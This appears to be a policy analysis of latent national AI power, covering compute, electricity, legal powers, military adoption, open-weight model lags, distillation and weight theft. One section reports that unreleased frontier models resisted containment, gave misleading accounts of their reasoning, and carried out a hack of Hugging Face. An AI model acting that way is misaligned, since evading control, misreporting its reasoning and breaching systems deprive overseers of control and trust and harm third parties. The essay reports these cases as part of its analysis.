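Few estimates are as accurate as the one for Omaha. Epoch AI thinks 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its analysts once mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Amazon cools its New Carlisle site with outside air, so the analysts have no large fans to count there, and they based several of the site's dates on how long earlier buildings took after their roofs went on.

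It is especially hard to tell whether a finished building is running. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May, but its October page gives only 419,000 for May. Infrared drone video from August showed which tents had warm roof vents. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI moved its date for the third and fourth buildings at Abilene from April to late May because of a post by Oracle.

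A rival government can study the same images, and probably better ones. It would usually have more than a year's warning of a new gigawatt site, far more than it could expect for a hidden workshop shaping uranium metal. It can also use the images to check companies' announcements. In January 2026 Musk called Colossus 2 the first gigawatt training cluster in the world, but satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

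A company that reuses an old building gives less warning, about eight months at Colossus 2 and four at Colossus 1. Images also don't show who is using the chips or what for. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute (range 30 to 79 percent). Sites under 100 megawatts are the easiest to miss. A state could try to hide its build-up by spreading its chips over many small sites, though slower connections between them would make it harder to train one large model.

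### Electricity in the United States and China

Like an idle factory, spare electricity and the ability to build more power plants are latent AI power. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*), about twice what they use now. The forecast comes from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, which also counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand (Morales 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centers would need more power than those markets now use at their peak, according to the outlook.

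China has much more room to grow. By official counts it added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added about 50. Most of the Chinese additions were solar and wind, which produce well below their rated capacity on average, so growth in electricity use is a fairer comparison. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts growth of 5.5 percent in China in 2026 and close to 2 percent in the United States. China uses about 10,400 terawatt-hours a year and the United States about 4,200, so in one year:

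- China: 10,400 × 0.055 ≈ 570 terawatt-hours, or 65 gigawatts running constantly
- United States: 4,200 × 0.02 ≈ 84 terawatt-hours, or 10 gigawatts running constantly

China's electricity growth in a single year exceeds the current consumption of all the world's data centers. In the United States, data centers already accounted for about half of the growth in electricity demand in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*.

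China also left more than 5 percent of its potential wind and solar output unused in 2025, according to preliminary IEA figures reported by AEA, an energy association. On output of over 2,000 terawatt-hours, that is at least 100 terawatt-hours, or 11 gigawatts on average. A data center couldn't easily use this surplus, because it varies with the weather and often arises where the grid is weak.

More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. At least 2,300 gigawatts of that seems to be renewable plants and batteries rather than data centers, so much of the queue is supply that data centers could use if the grid could carry it.

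### Can Chinese power outweigh American chips?

CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt's Law”* argues that electricity, rather than silicon, now limits how fast a country can add AI compute. On this view, countries that can mobilize electricity and compute quickly are on course to overtake the United States. China could make up for weaker chips by running more of them, even if they use electricity inefficiently.

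It certainly has the power to do so. Huawei's data center at Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and Colossus 2 uses about 0.85. The estimates below multiply these by the two companies' expected output in 2026, and by 1.3 for cooling and other overheads:

- Huawei: 0.88 million × 2.1 kW × 1.3 ≈ 2.4 gigawatts
- Nvidia: 23 million × 0.85 kW × 1.3 ≈ 25 gigawatts

The United States is short of electricity to run its chips, whereas China's shortage is of chips. Running all the chips Huawei makes this year would take less than 4 percent of the yearly growth in China's electricity use. Running all of Nvidia's would take about two and a half times the yearly growth in US electricity use. Many of Nvidia's chips go to other countries, and past growth in use is not the limit of what a grid can supply, but the contrast is large enough to hold despite both caveats.

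That doesn't put China ahead. Even if American data centers could add only 10 gigawatts a year, equal to the entire growth in US electricity use, that would be enough to power about 9 million H100-equivalents at today's efficiency, ten times Huawei's output.

The cap would also allow more compute each year as chips improved. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for electric power every ten. This implies that compute per watt grows about 1.4-fold a year. If that continued, 10 gigawatts would run nearly 40 million H100-equivalents of new chips in 2030. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million that year.

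China's electricity would matter far more if the United States allowed large chip exports to China, or if Chinese chipmakers solved their memory and lithography problems. American companies can also put chips in energy-rich allied countries, as the CSIS paper suggests, although Washington would have less control over the chips there.

### A small bill and a long wait

The opposite claim is that power hardly matters, because it is a small part of the cost and companies can pay whatever it takes. The first half is right. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction, land and utility work. If the servers last five years, the buildings last 15 and electricity costs 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, the yearly costs are roughly:

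- servers and networks: $5.2 billion
- buildings and land: $0.8 billion
- electricity, at 70 percent of capacity: $0.56 billion

Electricity makes up less than 9 percent of total costs, excluding staff and financing, so paying double for it would raise those costs by less than a tenth. Leaving the servers idle for a month would waste about $430 million of their working life, equal to the cost of nine months of electricity. Renting expensive turbines therefore makes sense for xAI if it lets the data center start even a few weeks earlier.

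But a whole industry may not be able to buy what one company can. The firm that rented turbines to xAI owned about 600 megawatts of them in 2025, and xAI was already using two thirds of that capacity. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that orders for gas turbines for data centers rose 70 percent that year and that transformers are in short supply. The IEA estimated in early 2025 that a large transformer could take up to four years to arrive. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that many of the planned on-site gas plants are still at an early stage, partly because AI data centers' demand changes too quickly for such plants to follow easily.

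OpenAI's partners are building 6.8 gigawatts of their own generating capacity, but Cleanview finds their sites slower and more expensive than competitors'. Given several years, manufacturers can probably make enough turbines and transformers, much as American machine-tool makers caught up with demand by 1943. But a government counting on a quick expansion would have to use equipment already on order.

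Well-funded developers can also be refused permission to build. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a site under construction, has banned future data centers, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*.

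## Computing power already installed, and models not released

A government that can't get a new data center approved or powered can still change what its existing ones are used for. It may also be able to use AI models that companies have trained but not released. Neither option requires construction, so turning this latent power into fielded power could in principle take weeks instead of years.

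### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A government that wanted to redirect American compute would therefore need to deal with only a few companies.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that five leading AI developers together probably used less than half of all the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. It puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic at probably over a million, and xAI at 600,000 to 700,000. The other two, Google and Meta, owned about a third of the world total, but their AI labs probably used only around half of what they owned.

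The rest ran smaller companies' models, open-weight models, image and video generators, research in biology and robotics, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media. The estimates for Google and Meta are the least certain. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that business serves Google's Gemini models as well as outside customers.

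### What a fifth of the rest would add

Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running. If the five developers used half of those, the other half was doing something else:

- compute in other uses: 16 million × 0.5 = 8 million H100-equivalents
- a fifth of that: 8 million × 0.2 = 1.6 million

If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running. If the developers used half of those, a fifth of the rest would be 1.2 million. If they used well under half, the figure would be higher.

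Redirecting 1.6 million H100-equivalents would provide almost as much computing power as OpenAI has, and nearly twice what Huawei will make in 2026. But some of those chips are outside the United States. At the 72 percent share given earlier, about 11.5 million of the 16 million were in the country. If all the compute that the five developers used was there too, only 3.5 million was left for other uses, and redirecting a fifth of that would yield 700,000. If 72 percent of the developers' compute was in the United States, the same as for everyone else, redirecting a fifth of what was left there would yield about 1.2 million.

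Even the full 1.6 million, shared among the five developers, would raise their compute by only a fifth. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, or by a fifth every seven weeks. The redirected chips would matter much more to a single national project that started with no compute. They would also matter more if a war over Taiwan stopped deliveries of new chips, since the developers could no longer count on their usual growth.

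This reserve may not last. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their supply each year, while the world total triples. Within five years they would be using about 80 percent of the total. Most chips would then already be in use for frontier models, so a government could only change whom those models served.

### Contracts, chips and sites

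Companies already redirect compute by contract. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic could take over Colossus 1 without any new construction. But the owner was willing to give it up, partly because the company was expanding Colossus 2.

Most other compute has users who would object to losing it. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which suggests that little compute was idle. A government that took a fifth of this other compute would be taking it from paying customers and would probably have to compensate them or the cloud companies.

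A data center can switch to new work without the retooling Ford needed to make aircraft engines, but not all chips suit all work. Chips that a company bought to rank advertisements may lack the memory or fast connections needed to train a large model, and a count in H100-equivalents doesn't show this. Google's and Amazon's chips also use different software from Nvidia's, so engineers would need time to move a training program between them.

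Slow connections between scattered sites also hamper training, but they matter much less for inference, because copies of a finished model hardly need to communicate. A government could run copies in dozens of places at once. The installed reserve is therefore better suited to running more copies of an existing model than to training a better one.

In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) propose two measures of this reserve. "National Inference Compute" would be the rate at which a country can keep producing model output of a given quality. "Compute Mobilization Latency" would be the time from a decision to use computing for a national purpose until the capacity is online, which is conversion time for chips that already exist. They point out that a country with far more compute than its rival might get little help from it in a crisis if that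 compute was decentralized and the rival's was integrated with its military and intelligence services.

### Legal powers over compute

In the United States, the main legal tool would be the Defense Production Act of 1950. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates the act's powers by how well established they are. The government regularly uses the act to put its orders ahead of other customers', including orders for software and IT services. It has much less experience using the act to make companies accept contracts and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities." It rationed copper and aluminum this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but courts have hardly tested the limits of this power.

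By this reasoning, the Pentagon would have a strong legal basis for demanding priority for cloud computing that Amazon or Microsoft already sells. To take over a whole data center, it would have to rely on the allocation power. Because violating the act carries criminal penalties, a company that objected would probably comply under protest and ask a court to block the order, which courts can sometimes do within days.

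The act is also close to expiring. Congress extended it only until December 11, 2026, in a stopgap funding law summarized in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. A long lapse seems unlikely, because a House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill to renew and rewrite the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The government is using the act to expand the electricity supply. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes up to $50 million for a two-year project that should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia.

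China's closest counterpart is its National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010. Once the state orders a mobilization, the law lets it requisition civilian facilities and equipment, with compensation, and requires their owners to comply. This power is more direct than the American one but covers much less compute. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, Chinese companies rent more than a third of their compute in other countries, where Beijing could not requisition it.

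### Stronger models inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control, and some have given misleading accounts of their reasoning. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

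OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had already delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but there is public evidence that the internal models are unusually strong. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Unreleased models were also responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, which is public evidence of the control problem.

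Rankings of public models therefore understate what American companies have. The seven months by which Chinese models trail on Epoch AI's index is a gap between released models. If both countries' companies keep their best models back for a while, the real gap is roughly

real gap = 7 months + American holding time − Chinese holding time

If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped releasing frontier models, the American holding time would grow every month. In public rankings, China would seem to be catching up even if its companies were falling further behind.

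### Why an internal model is not yet the state's

A company that trained an internal model can use it now, as the mathematical results show. The same model is latent power for the American government, because the government doesn't own it and may not agree with the company on how to use it.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had accepted those limits in its contract but now wanted terms allowing any lawful use. It later barred Anthropic from military contracts, and in September an appeals court let the ban stand, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The American military thus lost a supplier with some of the world's strongest models.

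Compelling a company to hand over an unreleased model could be harder still. Rozenshtein notes that, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, companies may reject priority orders for items they don't supply, and a company doesn't supply its internal models. The government could instead use its broader allocation power, or threaten to. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth's threat could work without a court victory, though Anthropic and the Pentagon ended up further from agreement.

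Even with the company's full cooperation, the government would still have to control the model. In the 1990s, India and Pakistan had little work left to complete a nuclear bomb, and they knew how to do it. By contrast, researchers have not yet found a way to reliably control the strongest internal models, and some at the companies doubt that they will, so nobody can say how long that step would take.

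### How fast the military adopts AI

The US military has taken up released models quickly. In January 2025, about 80,000 people in the Defense Department used generative AI, mostly models developed in-house. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its personnel access to commercial models. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, and about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day, according to a senior official cited in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026).

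*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), another report from the same week, gives a higher number. The platform can't have had 2 million users in one week if only 1.7 million people had ever used it, so the officials must have been counting differently or using figures from different dates. By either figure, more than half the workforce had tried it within ten months.

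Military personnel can try a chatbot without changing how an armed force fights. GenAI.mil began as a tool for back-office work and other routine tasks, and in September it still ran on an unclassified network. Officials planned to bring frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks later. By comparison, just over 100,000 personnel used Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for intelligence and targeting.

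New models also take time to reach the platform. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the platform started with Google's Gemini and that ChatGPT joined it at the end of August 2026, after months of security testing. A few months is short for military procurement, but AI is developing fast enough that a model can fall well behind the frontier in that time.

The Pentagon is short of compute as well. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said in September that "we don't have the capacity" for the amount of AI that people are putting into everything, and that the whole industry had the same problem. He wants the department to choose models no larger than each task requires. Redirected compute would help, since running models for soldiers and analysts is inference, which can run at scattered sites.

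Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it. He compared an armed force that cannot assimilate AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

### Does spread matter more than invention?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly argues that a country's technological leadership depends less on making breakthroughs than on spreading them through its economy (summarized in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?*, 2025). A general-purpose technology such as electricity raises productivity a little in any one industry. It changes the balance between countries only when many industries have reorganized their work around it, which takes many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. In the late nineteenth century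 Germany led in chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across far more of its industry and became the larger economic power.

Ding expects AI to follow the same path. *China vs. USA* (2026), a reposted South China Morning Post interview, describes a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades. In The Wire China, Ding says the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. If so, counting frontier models or top researchers' papers would make China look stronger than it is.

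One objection is that capable AI agents may spread much faster than machine tools did. A factory that switched to electric motors had to buy them and eventually rearrange the building, whereas an agent can work with the software a company already has. It might also do some of the integration work that used to require engineers. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while demand for frontier models was growing especially fast in coding and agentic work. GenAI.mil reached most of the Pentagon's workforce in less than a year.

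These figures show that access to AI can spread much faster than access to earlier technologies, but they don't measure whether organizations have changed how they work, which is the slow part in Ding's account. Pruet and colleagues suggest that users may still be treating AI the way factory owners first treated electricity, as a direct replacement for the old source of power. Much of the growth has also come from programming, where a company can test an agent's work quickly and cheaply. Large productivity gains in hospitals, construction or military logistics within a few years would be better evidence against Ding's account.

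Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the argument concerned long-term economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A cyber unit of a few hundred people could do a lot of damage with one very strong model, even if the rest of the economy adopted AI slowly.

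## Open-weight, distilled and stolen models

A state that can't wait years for chip factories and data centers might take someone else's model. It can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters, or weights. It can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), or steal a model's weights. Copying takes far less time than the construction projects described so far, but the state still needs chips to run the copy, and copying one model doesn't give it the developer's next one.

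Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the best model available for free download. Moonshot began selling access to it on October 23, 2026 and published the weights on November 4. Anyone can now download them from Hugging Face and run them independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer rewards a model for doing tasks well. Moonshot reports a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

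### How to compute a lag in months

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a simple definition:

lag = date the open weights appeared − date a closed model first reached the same score

K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, so K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By December 3 nobody had published a better open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Lags measured on release day therefore show open models at their best. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind when it was released on December 1.

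A lag in months doesn't say how much worse the open model is. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes the conversion with data from METR, a research group that rates models by how long a task they can complete half the time, measured in hours of human work. Mozilla puts the lag at about 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so

ratio of task lengths = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

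The best closed model can do tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open one can.

### Two months or eight

Published estimates of the lag range from about two months to about eight, partly because of who chose the tests. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of which were not public, it performed like GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

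CAISI's method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

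The two models look much closer on familiar tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, similarly finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly. Poor hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's result, since CAISI ran V4 on its own rented chips and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

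Tests also go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that each benchmark suits only models from a particular era, so using one set for all models is a mistake. Once the best models have nearly perfect scores on a test, weaker models can catch up on that test without catching up in general.

Small errors in a score can also produce large errors in the estimated lag. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, a score of 151.6 on its capabilities index, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 five months earlier, in November 2025. If K2.6's true score is at the bottom of the range, GPT-5 had matched it more than eight months earlier. If it is at the top, K2.6 was ahead of every American model on the list released before it. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since the ranges for other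 models are lopsided in the same way and some of the error must be common to all of them. But an estimate based on one model and one index could easily be wrong by a couple of months.

The lag also depends on the skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the best open model is further behind on cyberattacks than on general tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of 4 to 7 months on narrow cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and a somewhat longer gap on simulated attacks with many steps.

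| Source | Open model | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general index, on release day | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | best open model, since January 2026 | general index, average | 4 months |
| Mozilla | best open models | length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | narrow cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | cyber index | 6–7 months |
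| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | five fields, partly private tests | 8 months |

K3.1 Pro seems closer to the frontier than the models in the other rows. On a second index from Artificial Analysis, it scored 55, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026) says in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open or soon-to-be-open model had done so well against the frontier before. But these are general scores, and K3.1 Pro's predecessor did much worse on government cyber tests than its general scores suggested. A lag of two to four months is a fair estimate for general work, and six months or more is safer for skills that public tests measure badly.

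All of these estimates leave out the stronger models that American companies haven't released.

### Running one copy

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as K3, so what engineers have learned from running K3 should apply to it. Moonshot stores most of K3's parameters as 4-bit numbers. If all of them were, the weights would take up

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 terabytes

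Moonshot keeps some parts of the model at higher precision, which brings the total to 1.56 terabytes. Copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 21 minutes.

All of this has to fit in the chips' own fast memory. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it sends each token through only a few of its many specialized parts, or experts. It uses 104 billion parameters per token, less than 4 percent of the total, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. But the next token may need different experts, so the chips must hold them all. They also need room for a running record of every conversation.

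| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed to hold the weights | Chips used for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |

The last column is based on three setups run by companies or engineers. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s at $64 an hour, and the model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a setup in which the weights took up about 103 gigabytes of each chip's memory. CoreWeave, another cloud company, uses at least eight GB300s for each copy of the model.

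At Hyperstack's price, running one copy for a year costs about $560,000, which almost any government could afford. A government with the chips and a few good engineers could go from downloading the weights to using the model in under an hour.

### Running enough copies for a million people

Serving many people depends on how many tokens each chip can produce. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported that its servers produced about 1,850 tokens a second per Nvidia H800, a chip with the same arithmetic speed as an H100. Its model used 37 billion parameters per token. If speed falls in proportion to the parameters used, K3.1 Pro would produce

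1,850 × 37 ÷ 104 ≈ 660 tokens a second per chip

The number of chips then depends on what the million people are doing. In the first row below, each person gets 10,000 tokens a day from a chatbot, and peak demand is three times the average. In the second, each person has an agent writing nonstop at 77 tokens a second, the speed that Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives for Moonshot's own service. The rent is $2 per chip per hour, which is Hyperstack's price.

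| Use by a million people | Tokens a second | H100-equivalents | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 350,000 | about 530 | $9 million |
| Nonstop agents | 77 million | about 117,000 | $2 billion |

These figures are rough because they leave out the work of reading prompts and documents, which is considerable for agents. Long conversations would slow the chips further, while newer chips and better software would speed them up. The volume in the second row, 6.7 trillion tokens a day, is high but plausible. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, already processes more than 40 trillion a day, though that total may include tokens the models read.

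A small country could therefore give a million people a good chatbot with a few hundred rented chips. To give each of them a full-time agent, it would need more computing power than Epoch AI thinks Huawei has in its data center at Horinger. The first AI building there took twenty months to start running, and the country couldn't count on renting that much computing power at short notice either. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

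### Who allows the next release

A state that relies on downloaded models can keep the ones it has, because developers can't recall published weights, but it has no claim on future ones. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, it could fall further behind the frontier. Raschka's figures give a rough idea of how far, since they put the best American open model about three months further behind than K3.1 Pro.

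On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

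Under the draft, K3.1 Pro should remain available because its weights are already public. A successor might need a license if it fell within the listed technologies. Simplified licensing suggests that Beijing wants open releases to continue. It has good reason to, because they win foreign users for Chinese companies that are short of chips to serve them. But even a simple license would let the government delay or refuse a release. The government could let Chinese companies keep selling access to a model while the weights stay in China, which would leave foreign users dependent on Chinese servers.

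Washington has also considered restrictions. Mozilla says the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### What distillation transfers

Distillation is useful when the weights of the stronger model aren't public. The developer collects a large set of prompts, gets the stronger model's answers, and trains its own model to reproduce them token by token. In the original version, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the model being trained, or student, sees the probability that the stronger one, the teacher, gives to every possible answer. Training then minimizes

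loss = −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The probabilities contain a lot of information, such as which wrong answers the teacher considered nearly right. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the text, so the student learns less from each example and needs more of them.

Distillation can work very well. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen-32B, on 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's own model R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a difficult American mathematics contest. The same base model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead of on R1's examples.

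An earlier experiment was much less successful. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models hardly improved on tasks that the examples didn't cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's style but not most of its knowledge. The results differ because the small models of 2023 had too little knowledge for good examples to help, whereas Qwen-32B had already learned a lot of mathematics and could learn from R1's answers how to use it step by step.

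A state that distills therefore still needs a strong base model and the chips and engineers to train it. Distillation saves some of the trial and error that comes after that training. The student model also learns only what the teacher model's answers show. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so badly on cyber tests, which would make sense if K3 had learned from American models that refuse to write attacks for the public.

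The explanation looks weaker after K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse, and that the model's score on one hacking test fell from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. K3 had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot had evidently found a way to teach the skill within about three months of releasing K3.

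### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

- MiniMax: more than 13 million
- Moonshot: more than 3.4 million
- DeepSeek: more than 150,000

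OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives the same month that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories.

The three companies that Anthropic named did not immediately respond to reporters. DeepSeek had responded to a similar accusation in 2025, in the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its model might have learned from them indirectly. That response concerns earlier models and doesn't address the accounts Anthropic described.

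Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, and the company has a stake in them because it competes with these firms and supports export controls on chips. But the counts are specific, and Anthropic can see its own traffic. It is harder to judge how much the exchanges helped. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought DeepSeek's share was too small to make much difference, but he took the other two companies' volumes more seriously.

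DeepSeek's own experiment, which needed 800,000 examples to improve Qwen-32B so much, gives a rough scale. Anthropic counted less than a fifth as many exchanges for DeepSeek, but more than four times as many for Moonshot and sixteen times as many for MiniMax. Moonshot and MiniMax had enough material to improve a model noticeably, if the exchanges were well chosen. The exchanges would still have been a small part of their training data. At 10,000 tokens each, which is a generous guess, all 16 million come to 160 billion tokens, or about half a percent of the 35 trillion on which Meituan trained LongCat 2.0.

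The lag between open and closed models is some evidence that distillation doesn't let a follower catch up. Epoch AI at first estimated the average gap at three months, and in May 2026 it estimated four. Open models stayed behind while companies were apparently distilling millions of answers, though the gap might have been wider without distillation.

### What a thief would get

A state that stole the weights of a closed model would have the model itself, with no loss of quality. It could run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and retrain it for its own purposes.

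By Cunningham's estimates, stealing a model on the scale of K3 would save the thief at least 245 days of computing on 50,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips, five times the length of the final training run. The thief would also save the cost of engineers and data.

The thief would lack several things that the developer has, including the software for running the model efficiently. Open models show how much this software can matter, even when the developer helps. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that one technique raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 tokens a second to 370 on the same 16 chips. The engineers who set up K3 on H200s found that one of the two main programs for running it didn't work on their chips. A thief would have to solve such problems without the developer's instructions, and possibly on chips the model wasn't designed for.

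A thief would also lack the training data, the failed experiments and the people who learned from them, all of which go into the next model. Even so, a state with its own good engineers and enough chips might make one more generation from a stolen model by giving it more post-training. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from K3 this way, and released it 99 days after K3.

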